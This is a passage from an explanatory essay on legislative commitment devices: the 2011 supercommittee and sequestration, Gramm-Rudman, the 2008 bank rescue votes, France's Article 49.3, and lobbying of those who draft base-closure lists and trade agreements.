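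Breaking a contract or international agreement can have consequences that Congress does not control. A legislature that breaks a government contract may have to pay damages. It can pass a law that conflicts with a treaty, but the country remains bound to its foreign partners, who may respond by withdrawing their own concessions. This protection applies only once an agreement is in force. Colombia had no such remedy in 2008, because the United States had signed their agreement but not approved it.

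Congress can still pass a law to undo an automatic effect, and it can sometimes stop the process earlier without passing one. Senators stopped the veterans' hospital commission this way by refusing to confirm its members.

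## Penalties and crises as pressure to agree

Congress let base closures take effect automatically because it wanted them to happen. In 2011 it tried to force agreement by threatening an outcome almost nobody wanted, automatic spending cuts if the supercommittee could not agree on how to reduce the deficit. The committee failed, and the cuts began in 2013. The financial crisis had seemed to put more effective pressure on Congress in 2008, when the House rejected a bank rescue and passed a revised version four days later. But Congress had also added a good deal to the bill between the two votes, which may have helped it pass.

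### The supercommittee's terms

In the summer of 2011 the federal government had nearly reached the legal limit on its borrowing and was close to defaulting. President Obama and congressional leaders made a deal, which became the Budget Control Act on August 2. The act raised the borrowing limit and capped the spending that Congress decides each year, which was expected to save $917 billion over ten years. It left the harder choices about taxes and benefit programs to the Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, known as the supercommittee.

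The four party leaders in Congress each appointed three members of the committee, for a total of six Democrats and six Republicans. The committee's goal was to reduce the deficit by at least another $1.5 trillion over ten years, using any mix of tax and spending changes. *The Budget Control Act of 2011*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives the deadlines.

| Deadline | What had to happen |
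|---|---|
| November 23, 2011 | At least seven of the 12 members approve a plan |
| December 9, 2011 | Committees in each chamber release the bill without amending it |
| December 23, 2011 | Both chambers pass the bill |
| January 15, 2012 | A bill from the committee saving at least $1.2 trillion becomes law |
| January 2, 2013 | Otherwise, automatic cuts begin |

Neither chamber could amend the bill, and senators could not filibuster it. If one member had defected, the other party's plan could have gone to the floor, but it would still have needed to pass a Republican House and a Democratic Senate.

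The same act used silent approval for the borrowing limit. Obama could raise the limit further unless Congress voted to reject the increase and then overrode his expected veto.

### What the penalty threatened

The automatic cuts, called sequestration, cancel part of the money already provided for most programs, usually by a uniform percentage. Officials started with $1.2 trillion and subtracted 18 percent for the interest the government would save by borrowing less. That left $984 billion, or about $109 billion a year for nine years, with half to come from defense and half from everything else. Negotiators reportedly hoped that threatening both would give lawmakers a reason to agree on their own priorities instead.

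But the cuts spared much of what each party cared about most. Democrats could accept the penalty without agreeing to deep benefit cuts, because Social Security and Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, were exempt and Medicare could lose no more than 2 percent. Republicans could accept it because it would not raise taxes.

### Why no package emerged

*Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee* (Thurber, 2012) describes what each side offered. Democrats proposed $2 trillion to $3 trillion in deficit reduction through both spending cuts and new revenue. Republicans proposed more than $2 trillion, mostly through spending cuts. They eventually offered $300 billion in new revenue, which was too much for colleagues who had pledged never to raise taxes and too little for the Democrats. The Democrats offered large cuts to health programs, which angered their own supporters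 and did not satisfy the Republicans.

The members disagreed afterwards about how close they had come to a deal. According to Krawzak's *Uneasy Next Steps on Deficit* (2011), Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, said Republicans had turned down every revenue figure from $1 trillion to $250 billion. Senator Pat Toomey, a Republican, said he had offered $250 billion and Democrats had insisted on $1 trillion in tax increases. If both were right about the $250 billion, the two sides must have attached different conditions to it.

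Invented scores show why a penalty that both sides dislike might still fail to produce a deal. A score of zero means that nothing changes.

| Outcome | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on Republican terms | 4 | −6 |
| Deal on Democratic terms | −6 | 4 |
| Compromise | −2 | −2 |
| Automatic cuts in full | −4 | −4 |
| Automatic cuts with a 75 percent chance of cancellation | −1 | −1 |

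Each side prefers the automatic cuts to the other side's terms, since −4 is better than −6. If the cuts are certain, both prefer the compromise, which each scores at −2. But if they think there is a 75 percent chance that Congress will cancel the cuts before they do any harm, the expected loss from failing to agree is a quarter of 4, or 1, and neither side has a reason to accept a loss of 2. With these scores, the threat no longer gives either side a reason to compromise once the chance of cancellation passes 50 percent.

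Members had good reason to expect the cuts to be changed. The cuts were to start more than 13 months after the committee's deadline, with an election in between. Thurber thinks Congress would not have allowed this delay if it had really wanted to force a decision. Within about a month of starting work, members were talking about how to undo the cuts, especially those to defense. On the day the committee gave up, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said he would introduce a bill to stop the defense cuts. Obama promised to veto any attempt to escape the cuts without comparable savings.

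Some people outside the committee preferred the penalty to a deal. Daniel Mitchell of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged Republicans to "take the sequester and declare victory." Robert Borosage, co-director of a liberal advocacy group, told progressive members of Congress that the committee "must fail." Senator Rob Portman, a Republican on the committee, thought the automatic cuts had made its job harder. He said the cuts made investors confident that the deficit would fall, which made it easier to avoid decisions about benefits and taxes.

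The Los Angeles Times' *Super committee fails to agree on deficit-reduction plan* (2011) reports that party leaders apparently judged that failure would hurt them less than a serious compromise. The polls in Thurber's article suggest they had little to fear. Shortly before the deadline, 42 percent of people said they would blame Republicans more for failure, and 32 percent said Democrats. After the committee gave up, 55 percent blamed both sides equally. A penalty puts less pressure on a party that expects to share the blame for it.

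The committee also looked for ways to reach its target without cutting much. Official forecasts assumed that war spending would continue at its 2011 level for ten years, although troops were already coming home. Members of both parties proposed counting the difference between the forecasts and expected spending, more than $1 trillion, as savings. That would have nearly met the $1.2 trillion target without changing any policy.

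Thurber concludes that the committee was "predestined to fail," but one case can't establish that failure was inevitable. He also blames weak leadership, lobbying and a wide ideological gap. The delay before the cuts began made failure more attractive, but some members might have preferred even immediate cuts to the other party's terms.

### How Congress undid many of the cuts

In January 2013 Congress postponed the cuts by about two months and reduced them by $24 billion, and they began in March. The White House budget office called the cuts "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument" that was "never intended to be implemented," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026).

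For the spending that Congress decides each year, the penalty was mostly lower caps from 2014 onward. Congress raised the caps in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The table combines the defense and nondefense figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019). It leaves out emergency spending and much of the spending on wars, which did not count toward the caps.

| Fiscal year | Original cap, 2011 | After the automatic cuts | Final cap |
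|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1,047 billion | $950 billion | $1,002 billion |
| 2015 | $1,086 billion | $994 billion | $1,013 billion |
| 2017 | $1,131 billion | $1,040 billion | $1,070 billion |
| 2019 | $1,182 billion | $1,092 billion | $1,244 billion |
| 2021 | $1,234 billion | $1,146 billion | $1,299 billion |
| Total, 2013–2021 | $10,217 billion | $9,395 billion | $10,203 billion |

The automatic cuts would have lowered the caps by a total of $822 billion over the nine years, but Congress restored all but $14 billion of that. The final caps were $274 billion below the original ones for 2013 to 2017 and $260 billion above them for 2018 to 2021.

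The penalty did produce agreements between the parties, though not the kind its designers had wanted. Republicans and Democrats could not agree on how to reduce the deficit, but in 2013 and 2015 they agreed to raise the caps on defense and domestic spending by equal amounts.

The cuts to mandatory spending, which continues under standing law without a yearly vote, have lasted much longer. The original law would have ended them in 2021, but Congress has extended them ten times. They now run through fiscal 2032, and into 2033 for Medicare. Officials expect them to save about $38 billion in fiscal 2027, up from an estimated $17 billion in 2013. Congress suspended the Medicare cuts from May 2020 to March 2022, during the pandemic.

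Members of Congress had designed the cuts to be intolerable, but later used extensions of them to offset new spending. Official estimates count extending a cut several years ahead as a saving.

### The Gramm-Rudman targets

Congress had tried a similar threat in the Gramm-Rudman law of 1985, which set deficit targets and imposed automatic cuts if Congress missed them. Phil Gramm, who co-authored the law as a senator from Texas, told the Senate Finance Committee in 2011 that the aim had been to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action," never to trigger the cuts.

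The cuts took effect for fiscal 1986, 1988 and 1990. Congress later canceled the 1988 cuts as part of a budget agreement and reduced the 1990 cuts. In those three years the deficit exceeded its target by an average of about $60 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budget Sequesters*.

Then, as in 2011, some people preferred the penalty to a deal. A Cato Institute paper published during George H. W. Bush's presidency argued that Bush could use automatic cuts to reduce the deficit without raising taxes. He could veto a tax increase or a bill weakening the law, and Congress was unlikely to override him.

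The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 used the threat of automatic cuts to protect the savings from a deficit reduction plan Congress had just agreed on, rather than to force an agreement. It capped annual spending and required lawmakers to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. According to Van de Water, a budget analyst at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the threatened cuts covered the same programs as under Gramm-Rudman, but this time lawmakers were determined to avoid them. He quotes Robert Reischauer, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, who concluded that budget procedures are "much better at enforcing deficit reduction agreements" than at forcing lawmakers to reach them.

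One reason may be that the two laws required different things of a divided Congress. Under Gramm-Rudman, lawmakers on course to miss a target had to agree on a plan to avoid the cuts. After the 1990 agreement, they could usually avoid the cuts by not passing anything that broke it.

Reischauer's conclusion needs some qualification. The large automatic cuts approaching under Gramm-Rudman may have helped produce the 1990 agreement. The 2011 caps also protected savings that Congress had already agreed on, yet Congress kept raising the caps. Penalties can discourage lawmakers from breaking an agreement that most of them still support, but they are much less effective when both parties want to change it. Gramm (2011) himself said that the best a budget mechanism can do is "help force action."

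### The bank rescue of 2008

In September 2008 the pressure on Congress came from a financial crisis rather than a penalty it had written. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15, and other financial companies were struggling to borrow. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft bill. It would have let Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson spend up to $700 billion on mortgage-related assets that nobody wanted to buy, and barred courts from reviewing his decisions.

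Congressional leaders spent the next week turning the draft into a bill of more than 100 pages. They added oversight, limits on executive pay at companies that received help, and a requirement that the government share in any recovery. They also divided the money into installments. The last $350 billion would become available on the President's request unless Congress passed a resolution against it within 15 days, another use of silent approval. The program became known as the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP.

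President Bush and the leaders of both parties supported the bill, but on September 29 the House rejected it, 228 to 205. Democrats voted 140 to 95 in favor and Republicans 133 to 65 against. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 778 points that day, or about 7 percent, compared with 2.1 percent on the day the supercommittee gave up.

The Senate then passed a larger version of the rescue on October 1, by 74 to 25. The new version raised the limit on federal insurance for bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000, so that customers had less reason to withdraw their savings. Senators also added provisions that had little to do with banks, which extended a long list of expiring tax breaks, protected millions of households from a tax increase, and required many health plans that covered mental illness to treat it on equal terms with physical illness.

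On October 3 the House passed the Senate's version, 263 to 171, and Bush signed it the same day. Fifty-eight members switched from no to yes, 33 of them Democrats and 25 Republicans, and one Democrat switched the other way.

### What changed the votes

Members may have switched because of the market's fall, the additions to the bill, or pressure from constituents and party leaders, all of which came within four days. The bill needed only 13 of the 58 switches to pass. Either the market's fall or the additions could have been enough without the other if it moved a quarter of the switchers, so it is impossible to tell from the vote totals whether either was necessary.

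In *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (2010), the economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that members who had received more campaign money from the financial industry were more likely to support the rescue, and that strongly conservative members were less responsive to such influences. This helps explain who was open to voting yes, but not why so many changed their minds in four days, because the contributions they had received and their ideology were much the same on October 3 as on September 29.

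Under the setter model, a frightening alternative should let the drafter demand more from the legislature. In 2008, however, the leaders offered members more. Unlike the drafter in the model, they could not be sure how members would vote, and they had just lost a vote they expected to win. Another defeat might have been disastrous, so they had reason to make concessions to win more votes than they needed.

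### The need for a second version

A real danger probably put more pressure on members than the supercommittee's penalty, because they could see the harm immediately and could not repeal it. The deal over the borrowing limit also suggests this, since the two parties reached an agreement in August 2011, when default was close, then failed to reach another when the penalty was more than a year away. But these are only a few cases, and they involved different questions. The rescue did not require the parties to settle their long dispute over taxes and benefits.

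Congress could also change the rescue between the two House votes. House members could not amend it from the floor on either September 29 or October 3, but the additions were possible because the Senate could rewrite the bill and House leaders could hold another vote. If both chambers had been limited to a single vote on the original package, the defeat on September 29 would have ended that attempt, and Congress would have had to start again under its ordinary rules.

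Unlike a killer amendment, the Senate's additions were meant to attract supporters. But the tax provisions cost more than $100 billion, and many would have been hard to defend as part of an emergency measure for banks. A strict ban on amendments would have kept them out, along with the increase in deposit insurance, which was much more clearly connected to the crisis.

Thurber quotes a related criticism of the supercommittee by the political scientist William Bianco. Passing a difficult deal usually requires party leaders to find persuadable members and offer them something, such as minor changes to the bill. The supercommittee's rules prohibited such changes once it had approved a plan. A plan would have faced this problem on the floor, but the problem can't explain why the committee failed to produce one.

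A procedure could ban amendments but let the drafter submit a revised package after a defeat. The base-closure law allowed something similar at an earlier stage, when the President could return a list to the commission with objections. Resubmissions would have to be limited. Ali and colleagues showed that a drafter who can keep making proposals may eventually get everything she wants. A drafter who expects another vote also has less reason to make the first package acceptable.

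## France's Article 49.3

House leaders won the second vote on the bank rescue partly by changing the bill, but the British prime minister, John Major, won a second vote in July 1993 without changing his policy. About twenty members of his own party had helped defeat his motion on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. Major immediately called another vote and announced that he would hold an election if he lost. Polls suggested his party would lose that election, so the rebels gave in, and he won by 339 to 299.

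In *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies*, Huber (1996) uses this episode to introduce procedures that let a prime minister tie one policy to the government's survival. He found some version of these procedures in 17 of the 18 democracies he examined. France's is among the strongest because a bill can become law without the lower house voting for it.

### How a bill passes without a vote

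Article 49.3 of the French constitution lets the prime minister, after discussing the matter with the cabinet, stake the government's survival on a bill in the National Assembly, the lower house. Members then have 24 hours to propose a motion of no confidence. If nobody does, or if the motion fails, the bill passes. If the motion succeeds, the bill fails and the government must resign.

The motion needs an absolute majority of the Assembly's members, which is 289 when all 577 seats are filled. Only votes in favor count, so abstaining helps the government. Suppose 240 members support a bill, 285 oppose it and 52 abstain. In an ordinary vote the bill fails, 240 to 285. Under Article 49.3 it passes even if all 285 opponents vote to bring down the government, because they are four votes short.

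The prime minister also chooses which amendments the final text includes. Each use of the procedure covers only one stage of a bill, so a government may have to invoke it repeatedly on the same bill.

Until 2008 a prime minister could use Article 49.3 on any bill. A constitutional reform that year limited it to the state budget, the social security budget and one other bill per parliamentary session. Governments still have some leeway in choosing which type of bill to put a reform in. In 2023 the government wrote its pension reform as a revision of that year's social security budget, so the reform did not count as the one other bill. The law professor Anne Levade told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that constitutional changes meant to rebalance power are seldom enough to produce the expected result.

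The closest French equivalent of an up-or-down vote on a package is the "blocked vote" of Article 44.3. It lets the government demand a single vote on all or part of a bill, with only the amendments it has proposed or accepted. Members still have to vote, a simple majority decides, and a government that loses stays in office. The blocked vote can also be used in the Senate, where Article 49.3 does not apply. *Rationalizing Parliament* (1996), Huber's book on the French procedures, notes that critics often call both devices antidemocratic because they effectively take away members' power to amend.

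### Protecting a coalition from its own votes

France's previous constitution, in force from 1946 to 1958, produced coalitions of parties with contradictory aims. Governments had to keep asking for votes of confidence to hold these coalitions together, according to *Est-il un article de la constitution de 1958 aussi décrié* (2019). The drafters of the 1958 constitution wanted more stable governments. Huber thought the usual description of Article 49.3, as a weapon that governments use against parliament, missed the main reason they use it.

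His model does give the prime minister a great deal of power. In the earlier closed-rule example, the median member wants spending of 5 and accepts up to 6 if a failed bill would leave it at 4. Suppose the government's fall would be as bad for the member as moving spending another 2 points away from 5, perhaps because an election would follow. Rejecting the bill would then be as bad as spending 3 points away from 5, so the member will accept up to 8.

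A prime minister this powerful seldom needs to use the procedure, because members can work out what the prime minister would impose and agree on something acceptable beforehand. In Huber's model, prime ministers use the procedure when the parties supporting the government can gain from disagreeing in public.

Suppose spending is now 0 and a coalition has two parties, one whose voters want 3 and one whose voters want 7. Both parties prefer a compromise of 5 to no spending. In an ordinary vote, members of both would have to vote for 5 and defend it to their voters. Under Article 49.3, one party can publicly demand 3 and the other 7, knowing that the prime minister will impose 5. Senator Gramm's plan to lie down in front of the bulldozers worked in much the same way.

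Huber therefore argued that the coalition parties, more than the prime minister, decide when the procedure is used. This is difficult to test because prime ministers cancel the vote both when they lack a majority and when they have one but their supporters would rather not vote.

### The pension reform and Barnier's fall

Governments once used Article 49.3 sparingly. *Executive Accountability Beyond Outcomes* (Becher and Brouard, 2019) finds that they used it to pass 51 of more than 5,000 laws between 1958 and 2018. That changed in June 2022, when President Emmanuel Macron's allies lost their absolute majority. Prime ministers have used it 31 times since then, according to Causeur's *Retour du 49.3* (2026), which gives the following figures for Macron's presidency.

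| Prime minister | Uses | Bills | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Édouard Philippe, 2020 | 1 | An earlier pension reform, with about 40,000 amendments | Government survived |
| Élisabeth Borne, 2022–24 | 23 | Six bills, mainly budgets and the pension reform | Government survived more than 30 motions |
| Michel Barnier, 2024 | 1 | Social security budget | Government fell |
| François Bayrou, 2025 | 4 | Both budgets | Budgets passed; government fell later, in a separate vote of confidence |
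| Sébastien Lecornu, 2026 | 3 | State budget | Budget passed |

Borne's pension reform raised the retirement age from 62 to 64. She needed votes from the Republicans, a conservative party outside her coalition. Its leaders backed the reform, but some of its members did not. In March 2023, just before the Assembly was to vote, she used Article 49.3. The motion of no confidence fell nine votes short.

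Huber's account partly fits this case. Republicans who wanted the reform but feared their voters never had to vote for it, and could help it pass by not voting on the no-confidence motion. But they did not belong to the coalition, and Borne canceled the vote on the bill because she thought she might lose it. The procedure protected hesitant allies from their voters and also let the government avoid a possible defeat. Without a vote on the bill, nobody can say how much each mattered.

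In December 2024 Barnier's government became the first to fall over Article 49.3. An election that summer had left no party or alliance close to a majority, and the left joined the National Rally, the main far-right party, to pass the no-confidence motion. Huber's model assumes a majority that supports the government, and Barnier did not have one. The threat of an election was also weak, because the constitution bars a president from dissolving the Assembly twice within a year. Members who voted against Barnier knew they would keep their seats until at least the following summer. When members lose nothing if the government falls, Article 49.3 gives the prime minister no more leverage over them than a closed rule would.

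### Lecornu's promise and the 2027 budget

In October 2025 Lecornu promised not to use Article 49.3, so he would need majorities to pass his budgets. According to LCP's *Budget 2027*, he suspended the pension reform in exchange for the Socialists' agreement not to bring him down. An earlier government had enacted that reform without a vote in the Assembly less than three years before.

The social security budget for 2026 passed in an ordinary vote that December, which suggests that a government without a majority could still win a vote if it made enough concessions. The state budget did not pass that way, and in January Lecornu broke his promise not to use Article 49.3 and used it three times.

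Lecornu has the same problem with the 2027 budgets. The Assembly rejected the social security budget on October 23 and the state budget on November 4, according to Libnanews' *2027 Budgets*. A joint committee of both chambers then failed to agree on the social security budget. On December 2 the cabinet took the first step that the constitution requires, discussing the use of Article 49.3 for both budgets. Lecornu had not yet used it but could do so from December 8, when the social security budget was due to return to the Assembly.

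He would then need either the Socialists or the National Rally to abstain on the no-confidence motion. With a presidential election due in the spring, each has reason to show voters that it opposes him. A Socialist source quoted in Boursorama's *Le 49.3, option privilégiée d'une équation budgétaire impossible* (2026) could not see how a compromise would be reached. Many people doubted that the National Rally wanted to bring the government down, since the party could tell voters to wait a few months for it to take power.

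Lecornu could instead put the budget into force by ordinance (government decree) if Parliament misses its deadline. No government has done this under the 1958 constitution. An ordinance would probably have to use the original budget, while Article 49.3 lets Lecornu add any concessions he has negotiated.

If the Assembly voted the government out, the budget would fall too under Article 49.3, but a budget issued by ordinance would stay in force, according to a Reuters report in Mediafax's *Franța. Premierul ia în calcul trecerea proiectului de buget pentru 2027*. However, an ordinance would give Lecornu less reason and less room to compromise, and he has called it a last resort.

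### What voters think of the procedure

In *Prime Ministers and the Electoral Cost of Using the Confidence Vote*, Becher, Brouard and Guinaudeau found that prime ministers' approval fell considerably after they used Article 49.3 between 1979 and 2008. But prime ministers tend to use it on contested bills and in difficult times, so their approval might have fallen anyway.

Becher and Brouard avoided this problem with survey experiments. In the first, about 19,000 people read a short description of a hypothetical prime minister who proposed either to raise the wealth tax or to limit the number of refugees. The researchers randomly varied the prime minister's party, the proposal and its outcome. After heated debate, the proposal passed by majority vote, passed under Article 49.3, or failed because the prime minister withdrew it. People rated their satisfaction with the prime minister on an 11-point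 scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Using Article 49.3 lowered satisfaction by 0.084 compared with passing the same policy by majority vote, a drop of about 16 percent. Withdrawing the bill lowered it by 0.13, or 25 percent. For a prime minister without a majority, satisfaction was only about 0.05 higher after using the procedure than after withdrawing the bill. The procedure canceled nearly two-thirds of the popularity gained from passing the policy in a normal vote.

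People who agreed with the policy, and those who supported the prime minister's party, penalized the prime minister for using Article 49.3 about as much as everyone else did. But people who agreed with the policy reacted much more harshly when the prime minister withdrew it. A prime minister who worries mainly about those voters has a stronger reason to use the procedure than the average reaction suggests.

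Three later experiments changed the circumstances.

| Date | People | What the researchers added | Result for Article 49.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 6,438 | The source of resistance to the bill | Clear penalty if the government's own side was split or protesters filled the streets; almost none if the opposition filed thousands of amendments |
| March–April 2017 | 15,623 | The state of the economy, and the option of proposing nothing | On average, about as unpopular as proposing nothing |
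| July–August 2019 | 2,070 | Questions about democracy, competence and trust in the reform | Satisfaction fell by 0.041 |

The 2016 results suggest that voters accept the procedure when a majority uses it to stop obstruction, as Philippe could claim to have done in 2020, but penalize its use when the majority is divided, which is when Huber expects coalition parties to want it. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The penalty was 4.8 times larger when the majority was divided than when the opposition obstructed, but a gap at least that large could have arisen by chance about 12 percent of the time. The 2023 pension reform faced both a divided majority and mass protests.

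In the 2017 experiment, a prime minister's best choice depended on unemployment. When it was falling, proposing nothing was best. When it was rising, passing a policy was better than doing nothing, even under Article 49.3. When it was unchanged, passing a policy by majority vote was better than doing nothing, but using Article 49.3 was worse than doing nothing.

The 2019 experiment was designed to find the reason for the penalty. People who read that the prime minister had used Article 49.3 thought French democracy was working less well, but on average they did not think the prime minister less competent. Becher and Brouard estimate that the lower opinion of French democracy accounted for about 65 percent of the fall in satisfaction, though this estimate depends on assumptions the experiment could not check. The penalty was half as large as in 2016, when the survey had opened by explaining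 the arguments over Article 49.3 and a prime minister had just used it on an unpopular labor law.

Insulation therefore appears to do moderate political damage, at 4 to 8 percent of the full scale in the first and last experiments. That is probably enough to discourage a prime minister from forcing through an optional reform. The proposal in the 2017 experiment was to give more power to local governments, which few people cared much about, and even withdrawing it was more popular than using Article 49.3.

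A budget is different because a government has to propose one. If it has no majority, its main choices are to make concessions, use Article 49.3 or fail, and voters disliked failure more than the use of Article 49.3. This may help explain why prime ministers since 2022 have used the procedure mostly on budgets, despite its unpopularity. The experiments did not measure what voters thought of individual members of the Assembly. Voters may punish members who avoided a difficult vote much less than the prime minister who canceled it.

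## Lobbying moves to those who draft the package

Under Article 49.3, the French prime minister decides which amendments go into a bill, so anyone who wants a change has to persuade the government. Other packages that legislators cannot amend work in much the same way. People still have reasons to lobby, but influencing the draft becomes more valuable.

Suppose a clause is worth $10 million to a company. In an ordinary legislature, the clause has a 60 percent chance of becoming law if it is in the original draft and a 30 percent chance if it has to be added by amendment. Getting it into the draft raises its chances by 30 percentage points, which is worth $3 million to the company. If the legislature cannot amend the draft and has a 90 percent chance of passing it, getting the clause into the draft raises its chances from zero to 90 percent, which is worth $9 million.

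This gives the company more reason to try to influence who drafts the package, what criteria and data they use, and what they put in it. Total lobbying will not necessarily rise, and the company will not necessarily succeed. A commissioner with no voters to please may be harder to persuade than a legislator.

### Lobbying over base closures

Congress cared a great deal about who would choose the bases. According to Brito, an early plan let Congress and the administration each name several members of the 1988 commission. The Justice Department thought this raised constitutional problems, and Defense Secretary Carlucci did not want military advice from a commission he had not appointed. Instead, he consulted lawmakers about his appointments. In 1990 his successor, Richard Cheney, released his own list of 55 closures and realignments, and Democrats complained that 98 percent of the job losses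 would fall in Democratic districts.

The commissions also depended on data from the military services, which had their own bases to protect. Mayer reports in his Cato Institute article that each service resisted closing a redundant base if the work would move to another service's base. Critics accused the services of supplying inadequate data, sometimes late.

The clearest attempt to change a draft came in 1993. About a week before the Pentagon was due to send its recommendations to the commission, someone leaked an internal draft to *The New York Times*. Members of Congress with bases on the list lobbied hard that week, and the Pentagon removed McClellan, the Long Beach Naval Shipyard and the Presidio of Monterey, all in California.

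Brian Kehl, whose dissertation Brito quotes, was certain that California's politicians and interest groups had successfully pressured the Pentagon. The timing supports him, although officials may have had other reasons to revise an unfinished list. Two of the three bases were spared only briefly. The 1995 commission voted to close McClellan, and Long Beach failed to save its shipyard in the same round.

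Local governments and community groups in southern California spent nearly $1 million lobbying the 1995 commission, including at least $230,000 from Long Beach and Los Angeles for the shipyard. San Diego budgeted $200,000 to keep its bases off the list. By 1999 states and cities were hiring Washington consultants for rounds that Congress had not authorized. Illinois spent $3 million on direct lobbying in 2005, and the governor of Texas created a "BRAC Response Strike Force" of state and local officials. Some places hired retired military officials or former closure commissioners to argue their case.

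These sums were small next to a large base's value to its town. At an assumed $30,000 per job, McClellan's 11,000 civilian jobs would have paid $330 million a year. Raising the base's chance of survival by one percentage point would have been worth $3.3 million a year in expected wages, so $1 million of lobbying could make sense even if it almost never worked.

Once the commission had finished its list, members of Congress could do little except protest. Representative Frank Tejeda of San Antonio, which was losing Kelly Air Force Base, told the House in 1995 that he was probably engaged in "a primal scream."

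### Did committee members protect their bases?

Brito writes that no member of the relevant defense committees had ever had a base closed in his or her district, but gives no source. Kehl's figures support the narrower claim that most of the bases commissions removed from the Pentagon's lists were in states with a senator on the Armed Services Committee or, in the last two rounds, the defense appropriations subcommittee.

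| Round | Bases the commission removed | Number with a senator on a defense committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 4 | 3 |
| 1993 | 9 | 8 |
| 1995 | 5 | 5 |

Whether the total of 16 out of 18 is suspicious depends on what share of all the listed bases had a senator on these committees, which Kehl's figures, as Brito reports them, do not include. The share may have been high, because states with many bases have good reason to want a senator on these committees. If it was 60 percent, a random choice of 18 listed bases would include 16 or more with such a senator less than 1 percent of the time. If it was 80 percent, this would happen about 27 percent of the time.

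Beaulier, Hall and Lynch (2011), in *The impact of political factors on military base closures*, found no evidence that political influence affected closings in the 2005 round. *Another BRAC Now* (2018), an article in a military journal, goes further and describes the first four rounds as free of undue political interference. That description is hard to reconcile with the events of 1993.

Kehl's findings and the 2005 study can both be right because they cover different rounds. Influence may have weakened by 2005, or the lobbying by so many towns may have canceled out. The study could also have missed a small effect. The 1993 episode is fairly good evidence that politicians could sometimes get a base off a draft list, but nobody has shown that such pressure determined most closures. The heavy spending in 2005 is evidence that towns hoped lobbying would work, but it may have had very little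 effect.

### Who advises the trade negotiators

U.S. trade law (*Title 19—Customs Duties* of the U.S. Code) gives outside interests a formal role in drafting. Since 1974, it has required the President to seek advice from business, labor and other groups on negotiating goals, if possible before talks begin. The top advisory committee has up to 45 members, whom the President appoints on the recommendation of the U.S. Trade Representative, the country's chief trade negotiator. It must include representatives of labor, industry, farming, small business, retailers, consumers, environmental groups, and state or local governments.

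Below it are policy committees on subjects such as labor and the environment, and technical committees for particular industries and farm products. WITA's *The Private Sector and Other Stakeholders* counts 28 committees with about 700 advisers, 20 of them technical committees for industry and agriculture. The industry committees had more than 350 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Operations Manual* (2022). The committees have outlasted fast-track authority, and one committee's charter runs from 2026 to 2030.

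The law requires officials to consult trade advisers before and during negotiations as far as practicable, and to tell the advisory committees about any significant departure from their recommendations. Advisers cannot negotiate for the United States, and the Trade Representative does not have to follow their advice. The advisory committees can meet in private when an open meeting would seriously compromise the government's bargaining position. Advisers with security clearance can read classified draft texts long before Congress receives a bill to vote on.

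USTR's *Guidelines for Consultation and Engagement* allows any member of Congress to request a detailed briefing on trade talks, but a briefing does not necessarily give members a chance to comment on the draft text before the other country sees it. In 2023, Congress demanded that chance for future talks under a trade agreement with Taiwan. Negotiators must now show Congress the American texts before sharing them with Taiwan or anyone else outside the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2026).

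The committees must also report on each fast-track agreement within 30 days of the President's notice that he intends to sign it. The President must give 90 days' notice, so the reports reach Congress about two months before the signing, when the text can still be changed, though with difficulty.

Critics say the committee system favors business. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office argues in a letter that membership has leaned toward multinational companies and their trade associations for decades. Industry representatives reply that negotiators need specialized knowledge. GAO's *International Trade* (2002) gives some support to both points. It found that negotiators valued the committees but that the committees' membership did not fully reflect the American economy.

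### Lobbying before and after the signing

Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti (2022), in *Lobbying for Globalization*, used the reports that US lobbyists have had to file since 1995 to identify the companies that lobbied on trade agreements. In more than 99 percent of cases, the companies wanted the agreement to take effect. Most were large firms with business abroad. Manufacturing firms spent more than 10 times as much as industry associations and 58 times as much as unions, although unions can also influence politicians by endorsing them and mobilizing voters.

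The paper's explanation is that the biggest winners from an agreement gain more than the biggest losers lose. Lobbying has fixed costs, so only companies with a lot at stake find it worthwhile. Smaller companies that would benefit can leave the lobbying to larger ones, and companies that would lose have too little at stake to lobby against the agreement.

Companies supported the trade agreements almost unanimously before the signing, when negotiators could still change the text, and afterwards, when Congress could only accept or reject it. They also spent more when Congress seemed likely to reject an agreement. In 2016, when 12 governments signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, 276 companies filed 1,041 lobbying reports in support of it. So a ban on amendments does not end lobbying of the legislature if the legislature must still approve the package.

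The results do not show that fast-track caused companies to lobby earlier, because all the agreements in the data were negotiated under fast-track. Researchers would need to compare them with similar agreements that Congress could amend, and there are hardly any.

*Firms Lobbying for Preferential Trade*, an unpublished conference draft by Park and Stone, comes closer to testing where lobbying goes. It covers 1,352 of the world's largest companies and 24 trade agreements that the United States negotiated between 1993 and 2017. Park and Stone divided some of the companies into groups and compared how much each group's lobbying changed when talks began and when governments signed an agreement.

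| Companies | When talks began | After the signing |
|---|---|---|
| With executives on the top advisory committee | Lobbied the Trade Representative more | No detectable increase |
| With investments in the partner country, but not in either of the other groups | No detectable increase in lobbying the Trade Representative | Lobbied Congress more |
| Members of the drug industry's main association | Lobbied both more | Lobbied both more again |

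Companies on the committee concentrated their lobbying on the draft, as the argument predicts. Companies that mainly wanted lower trade barriers had less reason to care about individual clauses, so they waited until the agreement needed votes. The drug companies wanted stronger patent protection and sometimes tried to block an agreement until they got it. These findings are plausible but provisional, since the advisory seats were not randomly assigned and companies may have sought them because they already cared about the details.

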